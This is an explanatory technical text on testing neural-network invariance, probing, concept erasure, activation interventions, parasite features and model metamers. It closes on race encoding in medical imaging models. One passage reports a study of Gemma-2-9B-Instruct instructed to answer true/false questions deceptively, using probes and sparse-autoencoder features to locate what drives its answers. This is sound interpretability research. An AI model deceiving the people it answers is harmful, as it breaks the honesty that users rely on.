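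2. Check that they leave the correct label unchanged. Kvinge and colleagues, who rotated handwritten digits in steps of 45 degrees, left out the 9s for the same reason as Moskalev and colleagues.
3. Apply them to held-out inputs, meaning inputs the network did not see in training.
4. Compare the outputs for the original and transformed inputs, and do the same for each layer's activations.

Suppose a network that classifies photographs as dogs or cats gives one photograph a 95% probability of showing a dog. Out of ten rotations of the photograph, nine change this probability by 1 percentage point, and one lowers it to 40%, which changes the decision to cat. The average change is 6.4 points, the worst-case change is 55 points, and the decision changes for 10% of the rotations. If another network's probability dropped from 95% by 6.4 points under every rotation, its average change would be the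 same, but it would classify the photograph as a dog every time.

The average is useful when small errors add up, as they can in a molecular simulation. The equivariance error A is one such average. For a classifier, the rate of changed decisions matters more. The worst case matters most when a single failure would be serious or when someone can choose the input to cause one.

Many earlier studies measured the drop in accuracy, which is less sensitive. If rotating the images changes 5% of the network's classifications from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of the classifications changed.

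### What a clean result establishes

Let p be the probability that the decision changes for a random input and a random transformation. The probability of seeing no change in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the network's decision changes in 0.99% of trials on average, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 trials is 5%, and it is lower for any higher rate. Seeing no changes in 300 trials therefore puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A single changed decision raises that limit to about 1.6%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no changes.

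The trials must be independent, so each needs a new input. Kvinge and colleagues used 50 images with eight rotations each and found that adding more images hardly affected their averages. But a network that fails on one rotation of an image may well fail on others, so the 400 rotated images are not independent trials. If no decision had changed, we could have concluded only that the share of images with a changed decision was below about 6%. This limit holds only for inputs and transformations drawn in the same way as those in the test.

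Random trials reveal almost nothing about rare failures. Suppose every image has a 0.1-degree range of rotation angles in which the network's decision changes. A random rotation falls in that range once in 3,600 trials on average, so 300 trials have a 92% chance of finding no failure.

A search that tries finely spaced angles, or follows the gradient of the output with respect to the angle, is more likely to find a failure. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* that one can treat the transformations as attacks on the classifier and measure how complex an attack must be to succeed. Finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists, unless the set of transformations is small enough to try every member, such as the two signs of an eigenvector. Even then, the result covers only the inputs tested.

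### Normalised variance

The size of a change in a hidden layer's activations means little on its own. Multiplying a ReLU layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 makes every change in the ReLU layer's activations ten times larger but leaves the network's output the same.

Quiroga and colleagues therefore compare the variation that transformations cause with the variation between inputs. Let a(i, j) be a unit's activation for input i under transformation j. The normalised variance is

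NV = (average over i of the variance across j) / (average over j of the variance across i).

A value of 0 means the unit is invariant on the inputs tested. A value of 1 means transforming an input changes the unit's output about as much as switching to another input does. The table applies the formula to the |x| network, using the inputs 1 and 3 and their negatives.

| Quantity | Values for 1 and −1 | Values for 3 and −3 | NV |
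|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1, 0 | 3, 0 | 2.5 |
| h1 − h2 | 1, −1 | 3, −3 | 5 |
| Output with weights (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0 |
| Output with weights (1, 0.8) | 1, 0.8 | 3, 2.4 | 0.06 |

Quiroga and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured their response to 25 rotations, 25 scalings or 25 shifts. Augmentation lowered NV mostly in the fully connected layers near the output, and occasionally in the last convolutional layers. The pattern across layers had largely formed after one or two passes through the data, and it was nearly the same in 30 networks with different random initial weights. It changed with the data set and the type of transformation, so measurements on digits are a poor guide to how a network will handle photographs.

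Estimating NV takes few samples, and 24 inputs and 24 transformations gave results within 10.6% of those from 2,304 of each. Few samples are enough because NV is an average, but averaging also hides rare failures. NV also treats each unit separately, so a layer can have a low NV in every unit and still encode the feature in many small changes that a probe could combine.

### Separating invariance from equivariance

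A unit's activation may change because the layer has lost some information or because the information has moved to other units. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, propose two scores that help to distinguish these cases. The name stands for "subspace-based equivariance and invariance scores", and the method works as follows:

1. Record a layer's activations at every position in the image, for a set of images and for transformed copies of them.
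2. In each of the two sets, keep only the main spatial patterns, which together account for 99% of the variance.
3. Find a weighted sum wᵢ of the original patterns and a weighted sum vᵢ of the transformed ones that correlate as strongly as possible. Repeat this for r pairs, and call the correlations ρᵢ.

The scores are

S_equiv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ

S_inv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|.

Suppose a transformation moves a bright spot from the left of an image to the right. The left position before the move correlates perfectly with the right position after it, so ρ is 1. The weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine between them is 0. This pair contributes 1 to the equivariance score and 0 to the invariance score. If both scores are low, no linear map recovers the original activations well from the transformed ones.

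Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and tested it with small rotations, shifts and scale changes. S_equiv was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while S_inv started at about 0.11 and rose. Augmentation raised both scores in the deeper layers, with S_equiv going from about 0.45 to 0.62 and S_inv from about 0.28 to 0.41 in the deepest layer. Augmentation thus made the layers more stable without making them discard more spatial information.

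In a vision transformer, S_inv stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 throughout. But the researchers left out the class token, an extra position that such models usually use to produce their answer, so these scores don't measure how invariant the final representation is.

Kvinge and colleagues found that training with augmentation hardly increased equivariance. Their measure requires each filter's output to rotate exactly as the image does, while S_equiv accepts any linear relationship, so a network can do well on one and badly on the other.

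As published, the invariance score compares wᵢ and vᵢ after reducing each set of activations to its own coordinates. If those coordinates differ, a low score may partly reflect that difference.

### Invariant features or an insensitive network

Kvinge and colleagues measure how far the activations for each rotated image are from their average over all rotations. They divide this by the typical distance between the activations for different images in the last hidden layer, but not for the output probabilities. This explains how their untrained networks could have the most invariant outputs and the least invariant hidden features, since those outputs presumably barely changed between images either.

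A test of output invariance should also report how much the output differs between inputs with different labels. If that difference is small too, the network is insensitive to input changes in general, not just to the transformation being tested.

Kvinge and colleagues trained networks on rotated digits and tested them on images from other data sets. The hidden features of networks trained with augmentation were much more invariant than those of untrained networks, and only slightly less invariant than those of networks with built-in rotational symmetry. Lyle and colleagues and Moskalev and colleagues, by contrast, found that learned invariance broke down on unfamiliar data. These results may be compatible, because a modest average change in hidden features can still alter some outputs. Kvinge and colleagues describe the carry-over of invariance to unfamiliar data as mild, and suggest built-in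 symmetry where invariance is critical.

The choice of distance measure can reverse a comparison between networks. On the digits, the features of networks with built-in symmetry were more invariant than those of ordinary networks by Euclidean distance, but less invariant by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. One possible reason is that ordinary networks place different images further apart, which makes the differences between rotations look smaller.

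### Features that no formula can change

No formula turns a film review into the one its author would have written about a film of another genre. In such cases, testing invariance requires counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of the same case that differ only in the nuisance feature and its effects. Researchers can approximate these pairs by swapping words, such as "tasty Mexican food" for "tasty Indian food", or by pasting the same bird onto two backgrounds. Veitch and colleagues note that broader changes, such as reversing the sentiment of a whole document, are hard to automate.

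Without such pairs, we can only check invariance indirectly, using ordinary data, and the right check depends on the direction of causation. Two examples show how the wrong check can reject a good predictor.

- **The label causes the input.** A reviewer's opinion shapes the text. Suppose 80% of romance reviews are positive, compared with 40% of horror reviews. A predictor that reads every opinion correctly gives positive predictions at those same rates, so its predictions depend on genre overall. Among positive reviews, however, it is right 100% of the time for both genres. It passes the correct check, which compares cases with the same label.
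- **The input causes the label.** The text of a product review influences whether readers vote it helpful. The nuisance feature is the review's sentiment, and a predictor answers "helpful" whenever the review is detailed. Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are detailed, so the predictor passes the correct check, which compares all cases. Book buyers write more positive reviews and also vote "helpful" more readily. As a result, readers find 90% of detailed and 50% of brief positive reviews helpful, compared with 60% and 20% of negative ones. Among helpful reviews, 64% of the positive ones and 75% of the negative ones are then detailed, so the predictor fails the check that compares cases with the same label.

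There is an exception when the input causes the label. If the association is purely spurious and comes from data selection, not from a common cause, the correct check compares cases with the same label.

When the nuisance feature is a protected attribute such as race, these checks match two common definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the predictions to be independent of the attribute overall, and equalised odds requires independence among people with the same label. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether the direction of causation should determine which definition is ethically preferable.

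Passing the correct check still doesn't establish invariance, because the check compares groups of patients, not individuals. Suppose that scanning the same patients at another hospital would change 5% of the predictions from ill to healthy and 5% from healthy to ill, with equal numbers of each change among patients with the same label. The rates at the two hospitals would match, even though one prediction in ten depends on the hospital.

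Veitch and colleagues prove that, when the label causes the input, the counterfactually invariant predictor that is most accurate on the training data remains the most accurate invariant predictor if the spurious correlation changes. The result assumes that the causal relationships and the overall frequency of each label stay the same.

### Edits that change something else

A network's output may change because of a side effect of the edit rather than the intended transformation. Rotating a photograph by 45 degrees requires interpolating between pixels, which blurs the image. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that such artefacts lowered the measured equivariance even of networks designed to be equivariant. Shrinking an image leaves an empty border, which Quiroga and colleagues filled with reflected pixels because a plain border would have made the images unlike the training data.

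A control can separate the effect of rotation from the effect of blur. For example, one can rotate the image by 45 degrees and back, which blurs it but leaves its orientation unchanged. If this changes the output as much as the rotation did, the network may be responding to the blur.

In text, the side effects can be part of the counterfactual. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" reverses the sentiment and leaves the rest of the review alone. But Veitch and colleagues point out that an enthusiastic reviewer might also write a longer, more detailed review, which would be more helpful. The full counterfactual would then change the level of detail as well, and with it the true helpfulness label. A predictor that ignored everything sentiment affects would have to ignore some useful detail. The one-word edit tests only whether the prediction depends on that word.

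### Excessive invariance

A network can also ignore features it should use. A simple test is to make a change that should alter the label, such as replacing a waterbird with a landbird on the same background, and check that the output changes accordingly. This test finds only failures that someone has thought to look for.

Model metamers offer a more open-ended test. A metamer is an input that differs from a reference input but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. For example, in the |x| network with readout weights (1, 1), −3 is a metamer of 3 at the output but not at the hidden layer.

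Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers of photographs and speech. They recorded the network's activations for a natural image, then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to minimise

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖,

where x is the natural image and x′ the metamer. The network's weights stayed fixed. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched far better than those of random pairs of training examples and the network gave it the same class as the original. In an ordinary layered network, matching one layer also matches every later one.

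In the first image experiment, 22 people sorted metamers from five networks into 16 categories. They recognised most metamers from early layers, but did little better than chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Five networks trained on larger data sets gave similar results, as did two speech networks in a test where people had to pick the word they heard from 793 options. Training networks on images altered to fool them (adversarial training) made the metamers easier to recognise, but no change to the networks let people recognise the metamers as well as the networks did.

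These are clear cases of excessive invariance, since an image that nobody can recognise as a dog should not have the label "dog". But the search starts from noise, so these cases don't show how often a network makes such mistakes on natural images. Other networks also tended not to recognise the metamers that people couldn't recognise, which suggests that much of the excess invariance is specific to each network.

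#### Ensembles and gradient-free search

If the excess is specific to each network, an image that matches the activations of several networks at once should be easier to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by optimising each image for several networks in rotation. Other networks recognised about 42% of the late-layer metamers made with a group of convolutional networks, compared with below 20% in most earlier attempts. A group of ordinary transformers did not produce recognisable late-layer metamers.

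The scores came from about 25 other networks, not people. The networks recognised only 48% of the early-layer metamers, even though these looked recognisable to the researchers, so the scores may underestimate what people would recognise. The finding supports the idea that different convolutional networks share more sensible invariances, but each network is still just as invariant to noise.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images that change the representation in one layer as much as possible while keeping the response of a single later unit nearly the same. Their method needs no gradients, because an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the input of an image generator, keeps the most successful images and repeats. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it found images that differed more from the reference image in pixel distance than rotated,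 shifted or rescaled versions did. These images lowered the unit's response by 34% on average, so the invariance was only approximate, but the most extreme of those transformations lowered it more.

When 25 people sorted such images into 12 categories, they recognised more of the images made for the adversarially trained network than of those made for an ordinary one. The gap narrowed when the search altered deeper layers, because people recognised fewer of the images made for the adversarially trained network and more of those made for the ordinary one.

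The rise for the ordinary network is compatible with the metamer results because a late-layer metamer keeps the late layer fixed, while Tausani and colleagues change it as much as possible. Their image generator had also learned from natural images, which steers the search away from noise. An ordinary network can therefore tolerate changes that leave an image recognisable, such as a new viewpoint, as well as changes that make it unrecognisable.

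#### Metamers without human judges

The method also works outside vision and hearing, but there it is harder to decide whether an invariance is excessive. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made metamers for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. They show that if a node's input has d numbers, and r independent directions of change affect a layer's activations, then d − r directions leave the activations nearly unchanged. If the input has 1,000 numbers and the layer has 64 units, there are at least 936 such directions at every input. Having this many is not in itself a fault, because a classifier has to ignore most differences between members of a class.

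Since people can't recognise a node's class from a list of numbers, Xu and colleagues compared the similarity of the original and metamer features with the share of nodes whose predicted class stayed the same. By this measure, several standard architectures were extremely invariant, and changes to their design and training only partly reduced this invariance. However, the measure penalises a network for assigning the same class to very different features, even though two papers on the same topic can have very different features. Without a way to determine the metamer's true label, the test can't distinguish excessive invariance from the invariance the task requires.

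## Testing whether a network uses what it encodes

Changing a photograph's background alters many activations at once, so a change in the output doesn't show which of them caused it. An unchanged output doesn't show that the network makes no use of the background. For example, a network that computes |x| by multiplying x by its sign uses the sign, but outputs 3 for both 3 and −3. A probe can find the feature in a layer, but later layers may not use what the probe reads.

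An intervention changes the activations directly, without changing the input or the weights. Researchers can therefore trace a change in the output to one component of one layer, such as a unit or a direction. The result is reliable only to the extent that the intervention changes the whole feature and nothing else.

### Erasing a feature

The simplest edit removes the direction w that a linear probe reads:

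h′ = h − (w·h / |w|²) w.

The probe now reads zero for every input, but a new probe may still find the feature in another direction. Iterative null-space projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore repeats the step:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors for which its reading is zero.
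3. Train a new probe on what remains, and stop when it does no better than chance.

Each round removes another dimension, along with anything else the network stored there. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one step. For a feature with two values, it finds the best linear prediction of the feature from the activations, works out how much each unit's activation rises or falls with that prediction, and subtracts that variation. Afterwards the average activations are the same for both values, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess. LEACE makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that achieves this. A non-linear probe may still recover the feature.

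Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, erases a property from a layer to test whether the network uses it. The method runs the later layers on what is left and measures how the output changes. For a baseline, it removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. The method showed that how well a probe decodes a property need not correlate with how much the task depends on it, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Decodability is Not Causality*.

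### Erasure in two dimensions

In the bird classifier example, the hidden layer is (u, b), where u represents the bird's appearance and b represents the background. As before, u is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, b is 1 for water and −1 for land, and a positive score means "waterbird".

If we fit the erasure on balanced photographs, in which u and b are independent, both methods remove the direction (0, 1). A waterbird on land then moves from (1, −1) to (1, 0). With readout weights (1, 2), its score rises from −1 to 1 and the answer becomes correct, so we correctly conclude that the network uses the background. With weights (1, 0), the score stays at 1, and we correctly conclude that the network doesn't use it.

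We now keep the weights (1, 0) but fit the erasure on photographs in which the background matches the bird 87.5% of the time. In these photographs, u averages 0.75 when b is 1 and −0.75 when b is −1, so LEACE subtracts b times (0.75, 1), which has a component along the bird's direction (1, 0). Null-space projection removes (0, 1) in the first round, but a second probe can still guess the background from the bird with 87.5% accuracy, so the second round removes the bird as well.

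| Erasure | Score for waterbird on water | Score for waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Either method, balanced photographs | 1 | 1 |
| LEACE, matching photographs | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Null-space projection, matching photographs | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows would wrongly suggest that the network uses the background, although its readout gives the background no weight. The methods worked as designed, but in the matching photographs the bird itself predicts the background, so removing everything that predicts the background necessarily damages the network's encoding of the bird.

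Marc Canby and colleagues argued in 2025 that an intervention should be complete, removing all of the feature, and selective, leaving everything else intact. Newly trained probes can check both, but accuracy is too coarse a measure of selectivity. After the faulty LEACE erasure, the sign of what remains still identifies every bird correctly, even though the R² for predicting u on balanced photographs falls from 1 to 0.64.

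Balancing the data cannot remove overlap between feature directions that is part of the network's geometry. A layer can represent more features than it has units, and their directions then can't all be perpendicular. If two directions have a dot product of 0.6, moving the activations by 1 along one direction changes the reading along the other by 0.6. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) gives a bound on the resulting error in the output, which grows with the squares of these dot products.

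Miller and colleagues reduced the overlap by penalising it in a sparse autoencoder and then fine-tuning a small language model around the autoencoder. In one arithmetic problem, they replaced the feature for the name Mike with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer, 624. However, this procedure changes the model, so it can't show what the original model used.

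### Replacing a feature

Erasure can leave activations that no input produces. For example, (1, 0) describes a bird on neither water nor land. Replacement takes the new value from another input instead:

1. Choose two inputs that differ only in the feature, such as the same waterbird pasted onto land (the base) and onto water (the donor).
2. Run the network on both and record the activations h and h′ of one layer.
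3. Copy one component from the donor to the base. For a direction û of length one, the edited activations are h + û(û·h′ − û·h).
4. Run the later layers and compare the result with the original outputs for both inputs.

Copying the background component changes (1, −1) to (1, 1). With readout weights (1, 2), this raises the score from −1 to 3, the donor's score. The background component is therefore enough to account for the whole difference in score between the two photographs. If the score had risen only partway, some of the difference would have come from elsewhere in the network.

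In an ordinary layered network, copying an entire layer always reproduces the donor's output, so it provides no information beyond what testing the inputs provides. To locate anything, the test has to copy a component smaller than the layer.

### When a dynamics model uses a conserved quantity

A frictionless pendulum's energy stays constant as it swings, and probes can often recover it from a network that predicts the pendulum's motion. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested whether such networks use this information. They trained small networks to predict the next state of a physical system, froze them and fitted a linear probe for the system's conserved quantity. They copied the component along the probe's direction from one randomly chosen state to another and ran the network forward one step.

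Their measure, τ, is the correlation of the change in the output with the difference in the conserved quantity between donor and base. A value of 1 means the output follows the donor, and 0 means it shows no consistent response. As controls, they repeated the test with a random direction and with a probe fitted to shuffled labels.

They also trained a new readout on the same frozen activations to predict the conserved quantity or an equivalent quantity. For the pendulum, this was the largest angle it reaches. The table includes Poseidon-B, a pretrained 158-million-weight model of fluids and similar systems.

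| System and quantity | Probe's R² | τ, next state | τ, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electric circuit, energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Orbiting particle, angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Poseidon-B, kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The next state follows from the current position and velocity, which a small network receives directly. Energy is a function of the two, so it adds no information. Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses the quantity.

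The table supports the narrower claim that the same activations can serve readouts that rely on different features, as with last-layer retraining. The hidden layers are identical in both conditions and only the readout's objective differs, so a readout trained to output energy must get it from their activations. A comparison between separately trained networks is more informative. For waves on a line, the training objective affected what the hidden layer encoded. A probe recovered energy with an R² of 0.99 from a network trained to output energy, but only 0.13 from one trained to predict the next state.

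An edit could also change the network's predictions and still give a τ near zero, because τ is signed and positive and negative changes can cancel. A pendulum with more energy moves faster in whichever direction it is swinging, so an edit that made the network predict faster motion could raise the predicted velocity in half the states and lower it in the other half, leaving τ at zero. It would be useful to report the average absolute change as well.

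Quantities such as total momentum pose a different problem. Total momentum is a weighted sum of the velocities in the output, so editing it changes the output for purely algebraic reasons. Liao and Cao therefore treat these cases separately.

They also trained 12 networks on a task with a shortcut. A probe recovered the intended quantity from all 12 with an R² of 1.00. However, six networks relied on the shortcut and were only 14% accurate when it failed, while the other six were 100% accurate. The difference between the two τ values correlated with this accuracy at 0.97. The measure clearly separated the two groups, which the probe could not do, but because the groups were so distinct, the correlation doesn't show that the measure could rank networks within a group.

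### Features that a probe reads and features that drive answers

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, the components most closely aligned with it may not be responsible. Tiwari and colleagues studied the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct under instructions to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. A linear probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Projecting its direction out of the activations changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction as a whole affected the output.

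They then used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into 16,384 features and ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used the dot product of each feature's direction with the probe's. The other used the gradient, which measures how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes when the feature changes slightly. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.61 expected by chance.

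Next, they removed 16 features at a time, selected in different ways. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's reading.

| How they selected the 16 features | Answers changed | Change in probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading, including how active the feature is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
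| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the best-aligned features changed the probe's reading three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain the smaller effect on answers, because removing the best-aligned features took away more of the activations' length (13.9%, compared with 5.7%). Every edited output was still "True" or "False", which makes a general breakdown unlikely.

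But the features that changed the most answers also moved the probe's reading the most. The problem is therefore with ranking features by geometry alone, which ignores how active they are, not with using a probe to find them. Tiwari and colleagues draw the same distinction. The contrast was also weaker on statements they had not used for the rankings. Removing 28 features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for 28 features high only in the probe's ranking.

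In a test on 800 statements, removing the features switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so 12% of its "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of its "False" answers. Although the model answered "False" more often, its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

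### Parasite features

An intervention can also produce exactly the predicted change without revealing anything about what the network does. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Parasite Features*. A parasite feature combines a direction that detects some property of the input with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

Suppose a language model's hidden layer has two units. The first is 2 for a feminine subject and −2 for a masculine one, and the later layers ignore it. The second makes the next verb plural when it is positive and singular when it is negative. "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1).

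Copying the gender unit from "the woman" to "the man" gives (2, −1), and the verb stays singular. Copying the component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 instead makes the verb plural. The two inputs differ by (4, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (2, 2), so the edited activations are (0, 1). The test appears to show that gender controls the verb's number, although gender never affects it in the model. Copying from a donor of the same gender changes nothing, so the edit passes that control too.

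A search might find this diagonal, although nobody would choose it by hand. Distributed alignment search trains a linear map to find a component that, when replaced, changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the detecting and steering directions separate their cases clearly enough, a suitable invertible linear map always exists, even when the two directions are unrelated. In Pythia-1B, a small language model, they found a map that made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

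They also found a less obvious case in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 into the tens column. If the model stores this carry as a variable, copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A search restricted to rotations could not find such a component, but a search that also allowed a linear transformation of two dimensions could.

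Two further tests suggest that the component is parasitic:

- Removing the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Later layers may have compensated for the loss, so this is not conclusive.
- The same kind of search could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Carrying a 1 in ordinary addition has no reason to change the answer by 7.

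#### The orthogonality check

Sutter and colleagues also examined the geometry of the two dimensions:

1. Plot the activations for ordinary inputs, and find the direction that separates the two values of the feature.
2. Move the activations for randomly chosen inputs to points all over the plane, and record how the output changes at each point.
3. Find the direction along which the output changes, and compare it with the direction from step 1.

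In both parasitic cases, the two directions were perpendicular. The researchers compared these cases with the component through which the subject's number controls the verb's number, a connection that a competent model really makes. There, the directions were not perpendicular, and singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

Perpendicular directions are a warning sign but not proof. Sutter and colleagues note that the two directions of a parasite feature need not be perpendicular, so a parasite can pass the check. The test with other numbers is a useful complement. If the same search can connect a feature to outputs that the feature clearly doesn't control, then finding a connection to the proposed output is only weak evidence that the feature controls it.

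### Effects that an intervention misses

An intervention on a feature may have no effect even if the network uses that feature, because the network may hold other copies of it. Suppose three units each equal b, and the network answers "water" if their sum is positive. When b is 1, reversing the sign of one unit lowers the sum from 3 to 1, so the answer stays the same even though the network uses only b. Reversing two units lowers the sum to −1 and changes the answer.

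Liao and Cao saw a similar pattern when they varied the width of the hidden layer in a pendulum network whose output depended on energy.

| Hidden units | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's R² | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| τ for one direction | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

They attribute the decline beyond 16 units to redundancy, since wider layers have more room for copies that a single edit leaves intact. If so, a small τ is a lower limit on how much the network relies on energy, and a value near zero for the next state is weaker evidence in a large model than in a small one.

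The edit may also follow the wrong direction. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who could not steer a robot-control model by its task progress, define three grades of evidence:

- A feature is weakly decodable if a linear probe can predict it on new data of the same kind.
- It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, also gives the right answer after a change to the inputs on which the feature depends.
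- It is steerable if moving the activations along the probe's direction makes the model act as it would if the feature had really changed.

Their probe on an early layer reached only the first grade. Its estimate of progress hardly changed when they replaced "pear" with "apple" in an instruction to put a pear on a plate, so the estimate probably depended on the images and not the task. A probe on layer 10, trained with such swaps, did respond to the instruction, although its R² was only 0.33. They tried to steer with only the early probe, and probes on later layers no longer detected the added progress.

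Sparse autoencoders can also cause a test to miss a feature that the network uses. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained them on a toy network with known features and matched each feature to the autoencoder unit with the most similar direction. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched units never switched on when their feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one. Removing a unit that stays off subtracts zero, so the output can't change. But in some cases, adding the unit's direction to the activations still steered the feature.

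Several controls guard against false negatives:

- Train a new probe after the edit, both at the same layer and at later ones. If it still reads the old value, the edit was incomplete or a later layer restored it.
- Edit several directions or layers together, and check whether the effect grows.
- Apply an edit of the same size to a feature that the output certainly depends on, such as the label. If this has no effect either, the test is too weak.
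- Confirm that the component is active on the inputs in the test.

### Activations that the network never produces

An edit can also affect the output by creating activations outside the range that occurs in training. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, b − 3). In normal operation b is always 1 or −1, so this unit outputs zero and has no effect. If someone sets b to 10 to make the effect of the edit easier to see, the unit outputs 7 and may change the network's output.

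In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a related problem they called an interpretability illusion. Replacing activations along one direction can combine a difference that doesn't affect the later layers with a dormant direction, which hardly varies on natural inputs but affects the output when activated. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't necessarily wrong just because it involves directions that don't affect the later layers. The dispute is partly about what should count as a faithful description of a network. Either way, how the output responds to an artificial state doesn't establish what happens on natural inputs.

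The controls for false positives address different causes:

- Take new values from real inputs, keep changes within the feature's normal range, and compare the distance between edited and natural activations with the usual distance between natural ones.
- Compare the effect with that of random directions, using edits of the same size.
- Copy from donors with the same value of the feature. If the output changes, the component carries something else as well.
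- Check that the output is still sensible, as Tiwari and colleagues did by counting valid answers.
- Fit directions on data in which the feature and the label are independent, to avoid the overlap in the bird example.

Checking for unnatural activations won't catch every parasite feature. The network may normally use the steering direction, so an edit along it can produce activations that would be natural for a different input.

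### What each combination of results permits

The table combines a probe, a test that changes only the feature in the input, and an intervention on one component of the layer. "Not found" means the probe did no better than its baseline. Intervening is still possible in that case because copying a unit from a matched donor doesn't require a probe. The conclusions assume that all information passes through the layer, and they apply only to the inputs and edits tested.

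| Probe | Output when the input feature changes | Intervention | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Changes | Effect | The output depends on the feature. If the controls pass, the component carries at least part of that dependence, but other routes may exist. |
| Encoded | Changes | No effect | The output depends on the feature, but the edit missed the route. Look for copies, other directions or later repair. |
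| Encoded | No change | Effect | Either the network uses the feature and cancels its influence before the output, or the intervention is misleading. Check for overlap, parasite features and unnatural activations. |
| Encoded | No change | No effect | This is the best evidence that the network encodes the feature without using it, provided that the edit was complete and strong enough to detect use. |
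| Not found | Changes | Effect | The layer must encode the feature in a form the probe can't read. If the controls pass, the component carries part of it. |
| Not found | Changes | No effect | The layer must encode the feature, but both the probe and the edit missed it. The route is unknown. |
| Not found | No change | Effect | The component matters to the output, but nothing yet links it to the feature. Suspect a side effect of the edit first. |
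| Not found | No change | No effect | There is no evidence that the network encodes or uses the feature. A stronger probe or a broader edit could still find it. |

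## Patient attributes in medical imaging models

Networks trained only to detect disease in medical images also encode the patient's age, sex and race. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. A network that relies on race could miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. Testing whether a network relies on race is difficult because nobody can alter an X-ray to change only the patient's race.

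### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They define race as a social category, not a biological one. On chest X-rays, the networks reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 at the hospitals that supplied the training data and at least 0.91 at others (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Networks also recognised race from CT scans and mammograms. Radiologists had generally believed it was impossible to identify race from medical images.

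To find out what the networks were detecting, the researchers tried to predict race from other information about the patients.

| Information | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels, in two data sets | 0.57 and 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 or higher |

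Networks could still predict race after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels, which show bone. They usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. Some filtered images no longer looked like X-rays to the radiologists on the team, but the networks could still predict race from them. Because the information is so widespread, it would be very hard to remove from the input.

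A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75. Disease may contribute more than its labels suggest, or the balanced data set may have been too small. A combination of unmeasured factors could also explain part of the effect.

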